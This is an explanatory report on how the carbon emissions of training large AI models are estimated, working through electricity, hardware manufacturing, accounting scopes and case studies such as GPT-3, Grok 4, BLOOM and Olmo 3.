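# The carbon footprint of training large deep-learning models: electricity, hardware manufacturing and distributed training

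## How a training run is converted into tonnes of CO2

The carbon footprint of training a deep-learning model is the greenhouse gas emitted in producing the model. It is usually measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), the mass of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect. The footprint has two parts. Operational emissions come from generating the electricity that the computers and their cooling use. Embodied emissions come from making, transporting and disposing of the hardware, and some studies also include constructing the data centre that houses it.

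The footprints of training runs differ by orders of magnitude. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) estimates about 0.14 tonnes for one run of the Transformer, the 2017 translation model from which today's language models descend. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) lists a disclosed figure of 8,930 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. Wang and colleagues found energy or emissions figures for fewer than 0.2% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face, a public repository. For the other models, outsiders have to calculate emissions from whatever the developer published.

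The division into two parts matters for proposals to train on existing hardware, such as computers that volunteers lend over the internet. This might save some manufacturing and cooling, but it adds network traffic. Whether total emissions fall depends on how large each term was to begin with.

### From arithmetic to heat

A deep-learning model is a long chain of matrix calculations, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in the matrices. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a loop that typically starts with random parameters. The training data pass through the model, the software scores the output and adjusts the parameters, and the loop repeats. Each calculation is simple, but training takes a great many of them, nearly all additions and multiplications of decimal numbers, called floating-point operations.

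Anyone who knows the size of the model and its training data can estimate the number of operations before the run begins. A language model learns from text split into short fragments called tokens. Each token requires about six operations per parameter: two to pass it through the model (a multiplication and an addition) and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Empirical estimates range from five to eight operations, and Wang and colleagues use six.

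Graphics processors (GPUs) suit training because they carry out thousands of simple operations at the same time. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) do the same job. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) describes the machines at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, where a server holds four Nvidia H100 GPUs, two ordinary processors, memory and storage. A standard rack takes roughly eight to twelve server enclosures. The electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, which pumps, heat exchangers and cooling towers carry out of the building. A training run therefore uses electricity in the chips, the rest of the server and the building's equipment, and an estimate can go wrong by leaving out any of them.

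### The electricity term

The standard sum, which Patterson and colleagues set out in 2021, is a single multiplication:

> operational emissions = number of processors × average power per processor × hours × PUE × grid carbon intensity

The Transformer run used eight Nvidia P100 GPUs for 3.5 days, each drawing a measured 296 watts. At a PUE of 1.59 and 0.429 kg of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, that gives 316 kilowatt-hours and 136 kg of CO2e. The figure developers publish most often is GPU-hours, the number of processors multiplied by the hours they ran.

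Few people can measure average power after a training run, so many estimates instead use thermal design power (TDP), the manufacturer's rating for maximum sustained power. A server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kilowatts. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured a peak of 8.4 kilowatts on such a server during training. Newkirk and colleagues found that even demanding workloads averaged no more than 76% of the rating, and that estimates based on TDP differed from measured power by 27 to 37%.

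Using only the chips' TDP causes an error in the opposite direction, because it leaves out everything else in the server. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), which restates the formula, avoids this by counting local memory and network links as part of the "processor". In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the power of the GPUs and multiplied it by 1.74 to account for the other computing equipment. Two estimates of the same run can therefore differ by a factor of 1.74, even with the same measurements, if only one includes that equipment.

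Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling, pumps and losses in power distribution add 20% to the electricity the equipment uses. According to Patterson and colleagues, the US average was 1.59 in 2020, while the Google data centre in Iowa where they trained models had a PUE of 1.11. Fans inside a server count as computing equipment, even though they only provide cooling, because the server's own meter includes their power.

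Grid carbon intensity, the grams of CO2e emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, varies far more from place to place than PUE does. Writing for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, David Patterson gives 840 grams for West Virginia, which burns coal, and 80 grams for Seattle, which has hydroelectric dams. Wang and colleagues use a world average of 445 grams.

### When the hours are unknown

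If a developer publishes the size of the model and of its training data but no GPU-hours, an outsider can work back from the arithmetic:

> hours = total operations ÷ (number of processors × achieved operations per hour)

Most of the difficulty is in estimating the achieved speed. Manufacturers quote a peak speed that real training never sustains, because processors wait for memory, for the network and for each other. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the rate at which a processor performs the operations the model strictly needs, divided by the processor's peak speed. Patterson and colleagues measured the Transformer running at about 35% of peak on P100s and about 63% on Google's second-generation TPUs.

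Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail to check the method against a real run. Beam is a language model that uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, and Reflection AI trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. Six times the product of these numbers is 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The company used 6,144 GPUs, each with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, so the work would have taken 2.8 days at full speed. Average utilisation was 18%, which raises the estimate to 15.5 days. The run was also interrupted 103 times, typically for about an hour including the return to full speed, and only 77% of the elapsed time produced progress that was kept. Dividing by 0.77 gives 20.2 days. The run took 21.9 days, so this estimate is about 8% too low, while the estimate from peak speed alone is too low by a factor of eight.

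The rule of six also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a fixed body of text. Beam's pretraining took about 3.2 million GPU-hours. Reflection AI then ran about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks, or roughly 7 million GPU-hours, on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. An outsider would have no reason to expect this additional computation from the parameter count or the number of pretraining tokens.

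Low utilisation lengthens a run and also wastes electricity, because a GPU that is waiting for data still draws a good part of its full power. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, ran almost 3,000 short training jobs on six types of GPU. With one example per batch, utilisation fell below 1.3%, while power stayed at about 60% of its level with batches of 128 examples. Average utilisation at the larger size was 28 to 44%, depending on the GPU, so each useful operation in the small batches used more than ten times as much electricity. Few large runs are this wasteful, but the effect also occurs in ordinary training. Latif and colleagues cut the energy for training an image classifier to a quarter by raising the batch size from 512 images to 4,096.

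The formula that Wang and colleagues applied to thousands of models multiplies a chip's rated power by a utilisation factor and divides the computing time by the same factor, so the factor cancels. This would be correct if power fell in proportion to speed, but Enskat and Wiesner's measurements show that it does not. A separate multiplier for restarts and delays has to compensate for the error. The results are still usable as rough magnitudes. Wang and colleagues compared their estimates with disclosed emissions for 292 models and, after they removed outliers, 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two. For one version of Llama 3, they estimated 1,010 tonnes, while the disclosed figure was 1,900.

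### The manufacturing term

Manufacture causes its emissions once, before the machine has done any work. To charge a fair part of them to one training run, analysts spread them over the machine's life, which accountants call amortisation:

> embodied emissions of the run = embodied emissions of one machine ÷ hours of useful work over its life × machine-hours the run uses

The machine can be a server or a single GPU with its share of the server, as long as the hours are counted for the same unit. *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications* (2026) recommends the same procedure, which comes from life-cycle assessment (LCA), the standardised count of a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. Companies typically do not amortise manufacturing emissions in their annual environmental reports, as Patterson points out in his SIGARCH article, so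 a year of heavy purchasing looks worse in an annual report than in an LCA of the same machines.

A run's share of the hardware's manufacturing emissions depends on how long the hardware will last, which has to be estimated because most of its life is still ahead when the run takes place. Morrison and colleagues assumed four years for their H100s and estimated 0.013 kg of CO2e per GPU-hour, which they call a rough approximation because GPU makers do not publish the data. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) assumes ten years for computing hardware, following the practice of IDRIS, the French computing centre that operates the supercomputer. For the same total manufacturing emissions, assuming ten years instead of four cuts the emissions assigned to each hour by 60%.

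The manufacturing emissions assigned to each hour of use depend as much on how heavily a machine is used as on how many years it lasts. If a machine is idle half the time, each hour of use carries twice the manufacturing emissions it would if the machine were always in use. An analyst who divides by calendar hours leaves the emissions allocated to idle hours out of every user's total.

### An invented run

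Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 GPUs for 30 days, or 720,000 GPU-hours. Each GPU with its share of the server draws 1 kilowatt, close to what Newkirk and colleagues' 76% implies for an H100 server. With a PUE of 1.2, the run uses 864,000 kilowatt-hours. Suppose also that making each GPU and its share of the server emitted 500 kg of CO2e, and that a GPU does 20,000 hours of useful work in three years, or 40,000 in six. Manufacturing then adds 25 grams of CO2e per GPU-hour if the GPU is used for three years, or 12.5 grams if it is used for six.

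| Grid (g/kWh) | Hardware life | Electricity (t) | Manufacture (t) | Total (t) | Manufacture's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 3 years | 25.9 | 18 | 43.9 | 41% |
| 30 | 6 years | 25.9 | 9 | 34.9 | 26% |
| 400 | 3 years | 345.6 | 18 | 363.6 | 5% |
| 400 | 6 years | 345.6 | 9 | 354.6 | 2.5% |

Switching to the more carbon-intensive grid multiplies the electricity emissions by thirteen but doesn't change the manufacturing emissions, which depend on the grids where the factories are. Extending the hardware's lifetime halves the manufacturing emissions, saving 9 tonnes on either grid. That is a fifth of the footprint on the clean grid but too small to show in the rounded total on the other. Manufacturing's share of the footprint, such as 5%, therefore depends as much on the local power stations as on the hardware. If the GPUs managed only 10,000 useful hours in three years,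 manufacturing emissions would rise to 36 tonnes and exceed the electricity emissions on the clean grid.

### Which emissions factor, and whose emissions

The formulas don't specify which carbon intensity to use or who should report the result. For both, many companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting standards that divides a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from sources the company owns, such as a backup generator. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, including those from manufacturing its hardware.

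Scopes determine who reports a tonne of CO2 but do not change how many tonnes are emitted. A developer that trains in its own data centre on purchased power reports the electricity under scope 2. If it rents the machines from a cloud company, the same electricity falls under its scope 3 (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025, *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*). The cloud company reports that electricity under its own scope 2, so adding the two companies' totals counts it twice.

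The Protocol has required two figures for scope 2 since 2015, and GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) restates their definitions. The location-based method uses the average intensity of the grid where the company operates. The market-based method uses the intensity of the electricity the company has bought by contract. Suppose the invented company runs on the 400-gram grid and holds contracts for wind power equal to 90% of its consumption. Its location-based figure is 346 tonnes. Its market-based figure is 35 tonnes if the remaining 10% is also counted at 400 grams. In practice, Google's market-based factor for 2023 was little more than a third of its location-based one.

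Under the present rules, the wind power need not come from the same region or the same hour. A company can even buy certificates without buying the electricity, and Patterson argues that these certificates barely reduce actual emissions. He prefers hourly matching, which credits clean power only if it reaches the same local grid in the hour of use. The Protocol proposed a version of this for large organisations, but it received little support in the consultation that ended in January 2026. In July the Protocol's board asked for further work on several market-based approaches, and Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported that a new standard should appear in 2027. Market-based figures from different years may therefore not be comparable.

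Both methods share out emissions that have already taken place. To estimate what emissions would have been without the run, an analyst needs a marginal emission factor, which is the intensity of the power stations that respond to extra demand. An average emission factor is the mean intensity of all the generation on a grid. On a grid full of hydroelectric and nuclear power, the average may be 30 grams per kilowatt-hour, but if those stations are already producing all they can, a gas plant at perhaps 450 grams will supply the additional electricity. The invented run would then have an electricity footprint of 26 tonnes using the average factor and 389 tonnes using the marginal one. Someone deciding whether or where to train needs the marginal figure, because it estimates how much the run raises emissions, while the average figure gives the run's share of the grid's emissions.

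In *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues list both choices (average or marginal, location-based or market-based) among the questions that more data cannot settle, because people disagree about the method. They similarly distinguish between two uses of hardware emissions. A report on a model's footprint should include its share of manufacturing emissions, but someone choosing which existing machine should run the next job should leave them out because they have already happened.

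## The Evolved Transformer and GPT-3: estimates made from published details

The best-known figure for the carbon footprint of AI dates from 2019, when the press reported that training a single model emits as much as five cars do over their lifetimes. The figure came from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), which estimated that developing the Evolved Transformer, a Google translation model, emitted 626,155 pounds of CO2e, or 284 tonnes. Its figure for an average car, including fuel, was 126,000 pounds. Researchers at Google later found that the Evolved Transformer estimate was 88 times too high. Outsiders still estimate most footprints in much the same way.

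### From training steps to 284 tonnes

Google found the Evolved Transformer by neural architecture search, in which a program proposes many designs for a model, trains them briefly and continues with the ones that do best. The search covered about 15,000 designs and took 979 million training steps, each of which adjusts a model's parameters after it processes a batch of examples. Strubell and colleagues estimated emissions of 284 tonnes for the whole search and 192 pounds (87 kg) for one training run of the original Transformer. But they listed both numbers under the heading "Training one model", and the press mistook the larger one for the emissions from an ordinary run.

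Google's paper gave the number of steps but no energy figure. The search had run on TPUs, whose power consumption was not public, so Strubell and colleagues calculated what it would have emitted on Nvidia P100 GPUs. The larger of the two standard Transformers, called Transformer (Big), had needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight P100s. At that speed, 979 million steps take 274,120 hours. To estimate the power, they trained the Transformer on another Nvidia GPU for up to a day and repeatedly sampled what the hardware drew, which came to about 1.5 kilowatts for a machine with eight GPUs. They then applied the average PUE of the world's data centres in 2018 and the average intensity of the US grid:

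> 274,120 hours × 1.515 kW × 1.58 × 0.433 kg/kWh = 284 tonnes

### What the search emitted

Patterson and colleagues, some of whom had run the search, recalculated the figure in 2021 using information that outsiders didn't have. The search used 200 TPU v2 chips in a Georgia data centre for 6.8 days in December 2018. Measured power was 208 watts per chip, including its share of the memory, fans, network and host computer. At a PUE of 1.10, total electricity use was 7.5 megawatt-hours, and at Georgia's 0.431 kg per kilowatt-hour, emissions were 3.2 tonnes.

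Most of the gap came from a misreading of what Google had searched. To save time, the Google team tested candidate designs on a small stand-in for the full task, known as a proxy task, and scaled up only the winners. The proxy used Transformer (Base), the smaller standard model, which needs 2.3 times less computing per step than Transformer (Big). It also used batches of 4,096 tokens instead of 32,768, so one GPU could have done the work of eight. Together, the two differences make a factor of 18.7. With only that corrected, the 2019 method gives 15.2 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues concede that the mistake was easy to make because the necessary details were scattered over several subsections of the Google paper.

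The remaining factor of about five arises instead because Strubell and colleagues estimated the search's emissions at an average organisation with P100s, while Google had more efficient chips in a more efficient data centre. The tonnages between the first and last rows in the table below follow from the factors that Patterson and colleagues give.

| Correction | Factor | Estimate after it (t CO2e) |
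| --- | --- | --- |
| None (the 2019 estimate) | | 284 |
| Smaller model in the search | 2.3 | 122 |
| Smaller batches | 8 | 15.2 |
| TPU v2 instead of P100 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| PUE of 1.10 instead of 1.58 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Georgia grid instead of US average | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The grid made almost no difference, since Georgia's electricity was about as carbon-intensive as the national average. Emissions could have been much lower elsewhere. Patterson and colleagues calculate that the same search in Google's Iowa data centre would have emitted 0.6 tonnes, after credit for wind power bought hour by hour on the local grid.

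One error lowered the original estimate. The 2019 power measurements work out to 189 watts per GPU, while Patterson and colleagues measured 296 watts for a P100 training the same model, including everything in the rack. Using 296 watts would have raised the estimate to about 444 tonnes. An outside estimate can contain several errors that partly cancel, so a plausible total is weak evidence that the inputs are right.

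The 2019 table contained nearly everything needed for the correct answer. Another row lists the search as 32,623 hours on one TPU v2, but leaves the emissions blank because no power figure was available. Multiplying those hours by 208 watts, a data-centre overhead of 1.10 and 0.431 kg of CO2e per kWh gives 3.2 tonnes. The two rows are also inconsistent with each other. Eight P100s running for 274,120 hours make 2.2 million GPU-hours, so one TPU would have had to do the work of 67 P100s, whereas Patterson and colleagues measured a factor of about four on Transformer (Big). If Google had published the chip's speed and power, someone would probably have noticed the mistake immediately.

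It is also unclear which models the search's emissions should be attributed to, because a developer does not repeat the search for every model. Google reused the Evolved Transformer's design for Meena, a chatbot, and Patterson and colleagues estimate that this saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, fifteen times what the search had emitted. Their estimate compares the real training run with a hypothetical Meena built on the ordinary Transformer.

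Development can nevertheless emit far more carbon than the final run, and the 2019 paper has better evidence for this than the Evolved Transformer. Strubell and colleagues had the logs of their own project, a program for analysing sentences, so they did not have to guess what had run. Over six months, the project took 4,789 training jobs and 27 years of GPU time. They estimated its total emissions at 78,468 pounds, or 36 tonnes, compared with 18 kg for training the program once. If both figures are roughly right, this university project emitted eleven times as much as Google's search for the Evolved Transformer.

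### GPT-3 and its 552 tonnes

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had the highest emissions of the five large models for which Patterson and colleagues published new estimates. OpenAI had stated in its own paper that training took 3.14 × 10^23 operations. It then told Patterson and colleagues privately how fast its Nvidia V100 GPUs had worked (24.6 trillion operations per second, a fifth of their peak), how much power each had drawn (330 watts) and the PUE of the data centre (1.10). The calculation runs:

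> 3.14 × 10^23 operations ÷ 24.6 × 10^12 operations per second = 3.546 million GPU-hours
>
> 3.546 million GPU-hours × 0.330 kW × 1.10 = 1,287 MWh
>
> 1,287 MWh × 0.429 kg/kWh = 552 tonnes

The estimate of GPT-3's training electricity doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. Patterson and colleagues took the figure of 10,000 from an Nvidia press release, which implies a run of 14.8 days, but 1,000 GPUs running for 148 days would use the same electricity.

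The energy figure for GPT-3 is close to a measurement because the speed, power and PUE all came from OpenAI. GPT-3 ran in a Microsoft data centre, and Patterson and colleagues assumed that the data centre's grid had the average US carbon intensity for 2020. The result would be 103 tonnes at Seattle's 80 grams per kilowatt-hour and 1,081 tonnes at West Virginia's 840 grams.

Without OpenAI's help, GPT-3's energy use would also have been uncertain. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, estimated footprints for 234 models in a public database. For 103 of them, they had the number of operations but no training time, so they assumed that the chips ran at 27% of peak speed, a value fitted to better-documented models. That is a reasonable average, but GPT-3 ran at 20%. Assuming 27% for GPT-3 gives 2.6 million GPU-hours instead of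 3.5 million and, with the other inputs unchanged, about 400 tonnes.

Other published totals for GPT-3 differ. One is 502 tonnes, which matches the calculation without the PUE of 1.10, so it probably covers only the computers' electricity and not the rest of the building's. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives 588 tonnes, which would correspond to 457 grams per kilowatt-hour if the energy is the same. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's first language models of that name, uses a US average of 385 grams. At that intensity, GPT-3's 1,287 megawatt-hours make 495 tonnes, which is close to 502 but includes cooling and assumes a cleaner grid. Anyone comparing GPT-3 with another model therefore has to check what each total includes and which grid intensity it assumes.

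### Estimating thousands of models

OpenAI's cooperation was unusual. Wang and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to the 5,227 models on Hugging Face that had more than 5,000 downloads as of August 2025, but for most of them they had only the information the developer had posted. They estimated that training these models had emitted about 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000. They divided the models into three tiers by how much the developers had disclosed.

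| Tier | What is public | How Wang and colleagues estimate | Approximate share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Detailed information, such as the chip, GPU-hours or operations | From electricity and from operations, as a cross-check | 11% |
| 2 | Part of this, such as the operations alone | Typical chip efficiency and overheads fill the gaps | 40% |
| 3 | Little more than the number of parameters, or nothing | A trend fitted to parameter counts, or the average of comparable models | 49% |

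The shares are approximate because the tier counts add up to 6,638 repositories, more than the 5,227 models in the total.

Wang and colleagues also use the training region or emission factor if the developer names one. Otherwise they infer the region from the developer's computing facilities or institutional home, and if that fails they use the world average of 445 grams per kilowatt-hour. The French grid that powered BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, emitted 57 grams per kilowatt-hour. If a developer trained a model there and disclosed nothing, using the world average would make the estimate nearly eight times too high.

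A model with more parameters can take much less electricity to train. GShard-600B, a Google translation model from 2020, has 619 billion parameters, three and a half times as many as GPT-3, but it uses only 0.25% of them for each token. Patterson and colleagues found that training it took 24 megawatt-hours, compared with 1,287 for GPT-3. Wang and colleagues adjust for such designs when they estimate operations, but the amount of text used in training still can't be determined from a parameter count alone.

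The total is more reliable than the individual estimates because a small number of very large runs account for most of it. Llama 3.1 405B, at an estimated 8,176 tonnes, makes up about a seventh of the 60,000-tonne total. Fine-tuned models, which are existing models given a little more training, together add only about 4,000 tonnes. Large errors in the estimates for thousands of small models therefore matter less than errors for a few dozen large ones, and developers have published emissions for some of those.

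Wang and colleagues calculated the margin of 24,000 tonnes by squaring the percentage errors of the inputs, adding the squares and taking the square root. Errors of 30% and 40% in two inputs, for example, combine to 50%, not 70%. This method assumes that the errors are independent. A mistake that affects every model in the same direction, such as too low a PUE, would not average out.

Wang and colleagues also tested the method by treating details they had as missing. This changed 90% of Tier 2 estimates by no more than a factor of 1.2, and 90% of Tier 3 estimates by no more than a factor of about two. The test shows how much the missing details matter, but it can't detect an error in an assumption that both versions share. Comparing the estimates with disclosed emissions is a harsher test, and about a quarter of them were off by more than a factor of two.

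The total includes only the training of the released model. It leaves out failed experiments, hardware manufacturing and all closed models, so Wang and colleagues call it a conservative lower bound even for open models.

### Grok 4 and electricity from gas turbines

A single closed model may have emitted more than all of these together. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, has estimated the footprint of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. It arrives at 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and about 154,000 tonnes of CO2e, or 280 times the figure for GPT-3:

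> 246 million GPU-hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 GWh
>
> 310 GWh × 0.49 kg/kWh ≈ 150,000 tonnes

The 0.7 kilowatts is the maximum power of an H100 GPU. The factor of 2.03 adds the rest of the computing equipment, 1.2 is the PUE, and 0.75 is there because average power during training is about three quarters of the peak. Without the PUE, these figures multiply to 1.07 kilowatts per GPU. The measurements by Newkirk and colleagues imply at most 0.97 kilowatts for an H100 with its share of the server, but Epoch AI's figure also covers equipment outside the server, such as network switches. The estimate of electricity per GPU-hour is therefore credible.

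The number of GPU-hours is much less certain. Epoch AI started from what xAI had revealed about the preceding model, Grok 3, and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up its training since. It describes xAI's public statements about this as often vague. The emissions estimate is proportional to the number of GPU-hours, so if the true number was half as large, the emissions were also half as large.

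Stanford HAI estimates Grok 4's emissions at 72,816 tonnes, less than half of Epoch AI's figure, even though its chapter on energy draws on Epoch AI's data about models. Stanford HAI may have left out the equipment around the GPUs, because Epoch AI's calculation would give 76,000 tonnes without the factor of 2.03 for that equipment. This is a guess from the arithmetic, but if it is right, the gap is of the same kind as the one between the estimates of 552 and 502 tonnes for GPT-3.

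The last factor in Epoch AI's calculation, 0.49 kg per kilowatt-hour, is an intensity for natural gas. Colossus, the xAI data centre in Memphis where Grok 4 was in training, appears to have run mainly on mobile gas turbines at that time, so a grid average would probably not describe most of its electricity. The estimate would fall to about 121,000 tonnes with the US average of 385 grams, or about 135,000 with the 429 grams that Patterson and colleagues used for 2020. The error is modest because gas plants already supply much of the US grid. Assuming grid power for a site with its own gas turbines would underestimate emissions by a factor of sixteen in a region with a 30-gram grid, and overestimate them in a coal region.

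Even the 490 grams may be too low for this site. Mobile gas units generally lack the second turbine that large gas power stations drive with exhaust heat, so they burn more gas per kilowatt-hour.

On-site generation also changes the accounting. If the company owns the turbines, their emissions count as scope 1, which certificates for wind power bought elsewhere do not reduce. The choice between average and marginal emission factors matters less too, because when turbines run to supply a training job, the gas they burn is close to the extra gas burned because of the job.

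### How closely outside estimates agree

Several groups have estimated training emissions for the same models, and comparing their results gives some idea of how much their methods and assumptions matter. Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compiled training emissions for ten models and marked which figures came from developers and which were estimates. The table lists their figures beside those from the other groups. DeepSeek-V3, from China, and Falcon 180B, from the United Arab Emirates, both have public weights.

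| Model | Lower estimate (t CO2e) | Higher estimate (t CO2e) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 552 (Raza and colleagues) | 588 (Stanford HAI) | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 545 (Raza and colleagues) | 597 (Stanford HAI) | 1.1 |
| Grok 4 | 72,816 (Stanford HAI) | 154,000 (Epoch AI) | 2.1 |
| Falcon 180B | 1,200 (Raza and colleagues) | 2,973 (Stanford HAI) | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 4,240 (Raza and colleagues) | 18,870 (Raza and colleagues) | 4.5 |

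OpenAI published neither the amount of computation nor the hardware used to train GPT-4, so Raza and colleagues give a range drawn from secondary estimates. Morand and colleagues used unofficial figures for GPU-hours and estimated 15,000 tonnes, including hardware manufacturing. Agreement between estimates doesn't prove that they are accurate, because the groups often start from the same databases and few disclosures.

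A better test is to compare an estimate with a measured run. Patterson and colleagues tested two online calculators this way, both of which estimate emissions from details such as the type of processor, the running time and the region. The ML Emissions Calculator's estimates were 0.53 to 1.64 times their own figures, and Green Algorithms' were 0.91 to 2.42 times. An outsider with good information about a run can therefore expect to estimate its emissions to within a factor of about two.

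Location is the input that most easily pushes an estimate beyond that range. When Morand and colleagues checked their results against published figures, one of the largest differences was for BLOOM, at 220 tonnes instead of 50 to 80. They attribute it to their assumptions about where the training took place and which electricity it used. The amount of energy was already known, since the developers had reported 433 megawatt-hours in *BLOOM* (2022). Some researchers ignore location on purpose. The LLaMA paper applies the US average carbon intensity to every model it compares, including BLOOM, to show what each would have emitted in the same data centre. This allows a fair comparison, but the resulting tonnages are hypothetical.

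Outside estimates are accurate enough to show large differences between models. Even the lower figure for Grok 4 is more than a hundred times the highest one for GPT-3, and no plausible error in PUE or grid intensity would explain that difference. But the estimates are too coarse to rank two models whose footprints differ by 30%, or to verify that a developer has cut its emissions by that much from one model to the next. The data they rely on is also becoming scarcer. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

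An outsider can work out roughly how much computation the final training run required from the model's size and training data, but only the developer has logs of the experiments and abandoned runs that came before it. Morand and colleagues leave these out of their estimates and note that they can make up at least half of the total footprint.

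## BLOOM and Olmo 3: footprints reported by the developers

The developers of BLOOM and Olmo 3, two openly available language models, have published much of the information that outsiders usually have to guess. BLOOM's reported footprint is 50.5 tonnes of CO2e, and Olmo 3's is about 4,251 tonnes. The totals are not comparable, because BLOOM's covers a single training run while Olmo 3's covers a whole development project, including all its experiments. Even the developers had to assume some inputs, but they published enough detail for readers to check how much those assumptions affect the totals.

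### BLOOM: from 25 tonnes to 50

More than a thousand researchers built BLOOM between May 2021 and May 2022 in the BigScience project. The model has 176 billion parameters and was trained on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Training took 118 days on 384 Nvidia A100 GPUs in Jean Zay, a French supercomputer operated by IDRIS, and used 1,082,990 GPU-hours. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) breaks down the emissions from this run as follows.

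| Component | Electricity (MWh) | Emissions (t CO2e) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active power of the GPUs | 433 | 24.7 | 49% |
| Idle power, including network and cooling | 257 | 14.6 | 29% |
| Manufacture of the servers | | 7.6 | 15% |
| Manufacture of the GPUs | | 3.6 | 7% |
| Total | 690 | 50.5 | 100% |

Luccioni and colleagues could not track power over the entire run, so they estimated the 433 megawatt-hours by multiplying the GPU-hours by the A100's thermal design power of 400 watts. They justified this by observing that the GPUs were almost always close to 100% busy. They left out the servers' CPUs, which use about a fortieth as much energy as the GPUs. The French grid emitted about 57 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, so the estimated emissions from this electricity are 24.7 tonnes of CO2e.

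Luccioni and colleagues measured idle power. With the servers switched off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kilowatts. Switching the servers on without giving them work added 64 kilowatts, and training BLOOM added another 109, for a total of 200. A little more than half of the electricity therefore went into running the training program. They applied the first two figures, 91 kilowatts together, to the whole run, which added 14.6 tonnes to the estimated footprint.

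Multiplying by PUE, the usual correction for overheads, would have missed most of this. Jean Zay's PUE is 1.2, which would raise 24.7 tonnes to only 30. PUE treats all the electricity a server draws as useful, including what it draws while idle. Idle power also matters for volunteer training, since a computer its owner has switched on for other reasons draws idle power whether or not it is training a model.

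The published total is probably somewhat too high, however, because it counts the GPUs' idle power twice, once in each GPU's rated 400 watts and again in the 64 kilowatts. If the measured 200 kilowatts cover the servers that trained BLOOM, then 118 days at that power come to about 568 megawatt-hours, or 32 tonnes, compared with 39 tonnes for the published electricity components. With manufacturing included, the total would be about 44 tonnes instead of 50.

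For manufacturing, Luccioni and colleagues assumed that the machines last six years and are in use 85% of the time. They used the published emissions of a similar server, and a placeholder of 150 kg for each GPU because Nvidia had published no figure. The French grid also makes manufacturing's 22% share considerably larger by keeping electricity emissions low.

BigScience used 3.46 million GPU-hours for the whole project. Active power accounted for 66.3 tonnes of emissions, 37% of which came from BLOOM's final run. Training a trial model with 104 billion parameters emitted 15.2 tonnes, training one with a billion parameters emitted 9.1, and testing the models emitted 2.5. Luccioni and colleagues give a project total of 123.8 tonnes, including idle power and manufacturing, but their components don't seem to add up to this. Active power and manufacturing account for 66.3 and 35.9 tonnes. If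 idle power bore the same proportion to active power as in the final run, it would add about 39 tonnes, bringing the total to about 141.

### Olmo 3: measured GPUs and assumed overheads

Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle. It comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and each size has two variants. Instruct answers directly, while Think writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Morrison and colleagues recorded the power of the GPUs at intervals of less than a second, instead of relying on the manufacturer's rating. They then multiplied by 1.74 for the rest of the computing equipment, by a PUE of 1.2 and by the 0.332 kg of CO2e per kilowatt-hour that the local utility in Texas reports. For the largest run, the pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter model, the calculation is:

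> 1.05 million GPU-hours × 0.649 kW × 1.74 × 1.2 = 1,423 MWh
>
> 1,423 MWh × 0.332 kg/kWh = 472 tonnes

The table shows their results for the whole project.

| Category | GPU-hours (millions) | Emissions (t CO2e) | Share of emissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final training runs | 1.49 | 647 | 15% |
| Development | 6.85 | 2,757 | 65% |
| Data generation | 4.87 | 675 | 16% |
| Hardware manufacture | | 172 | 4% |
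| Total | 13.2 | about 4,251 | 100% |

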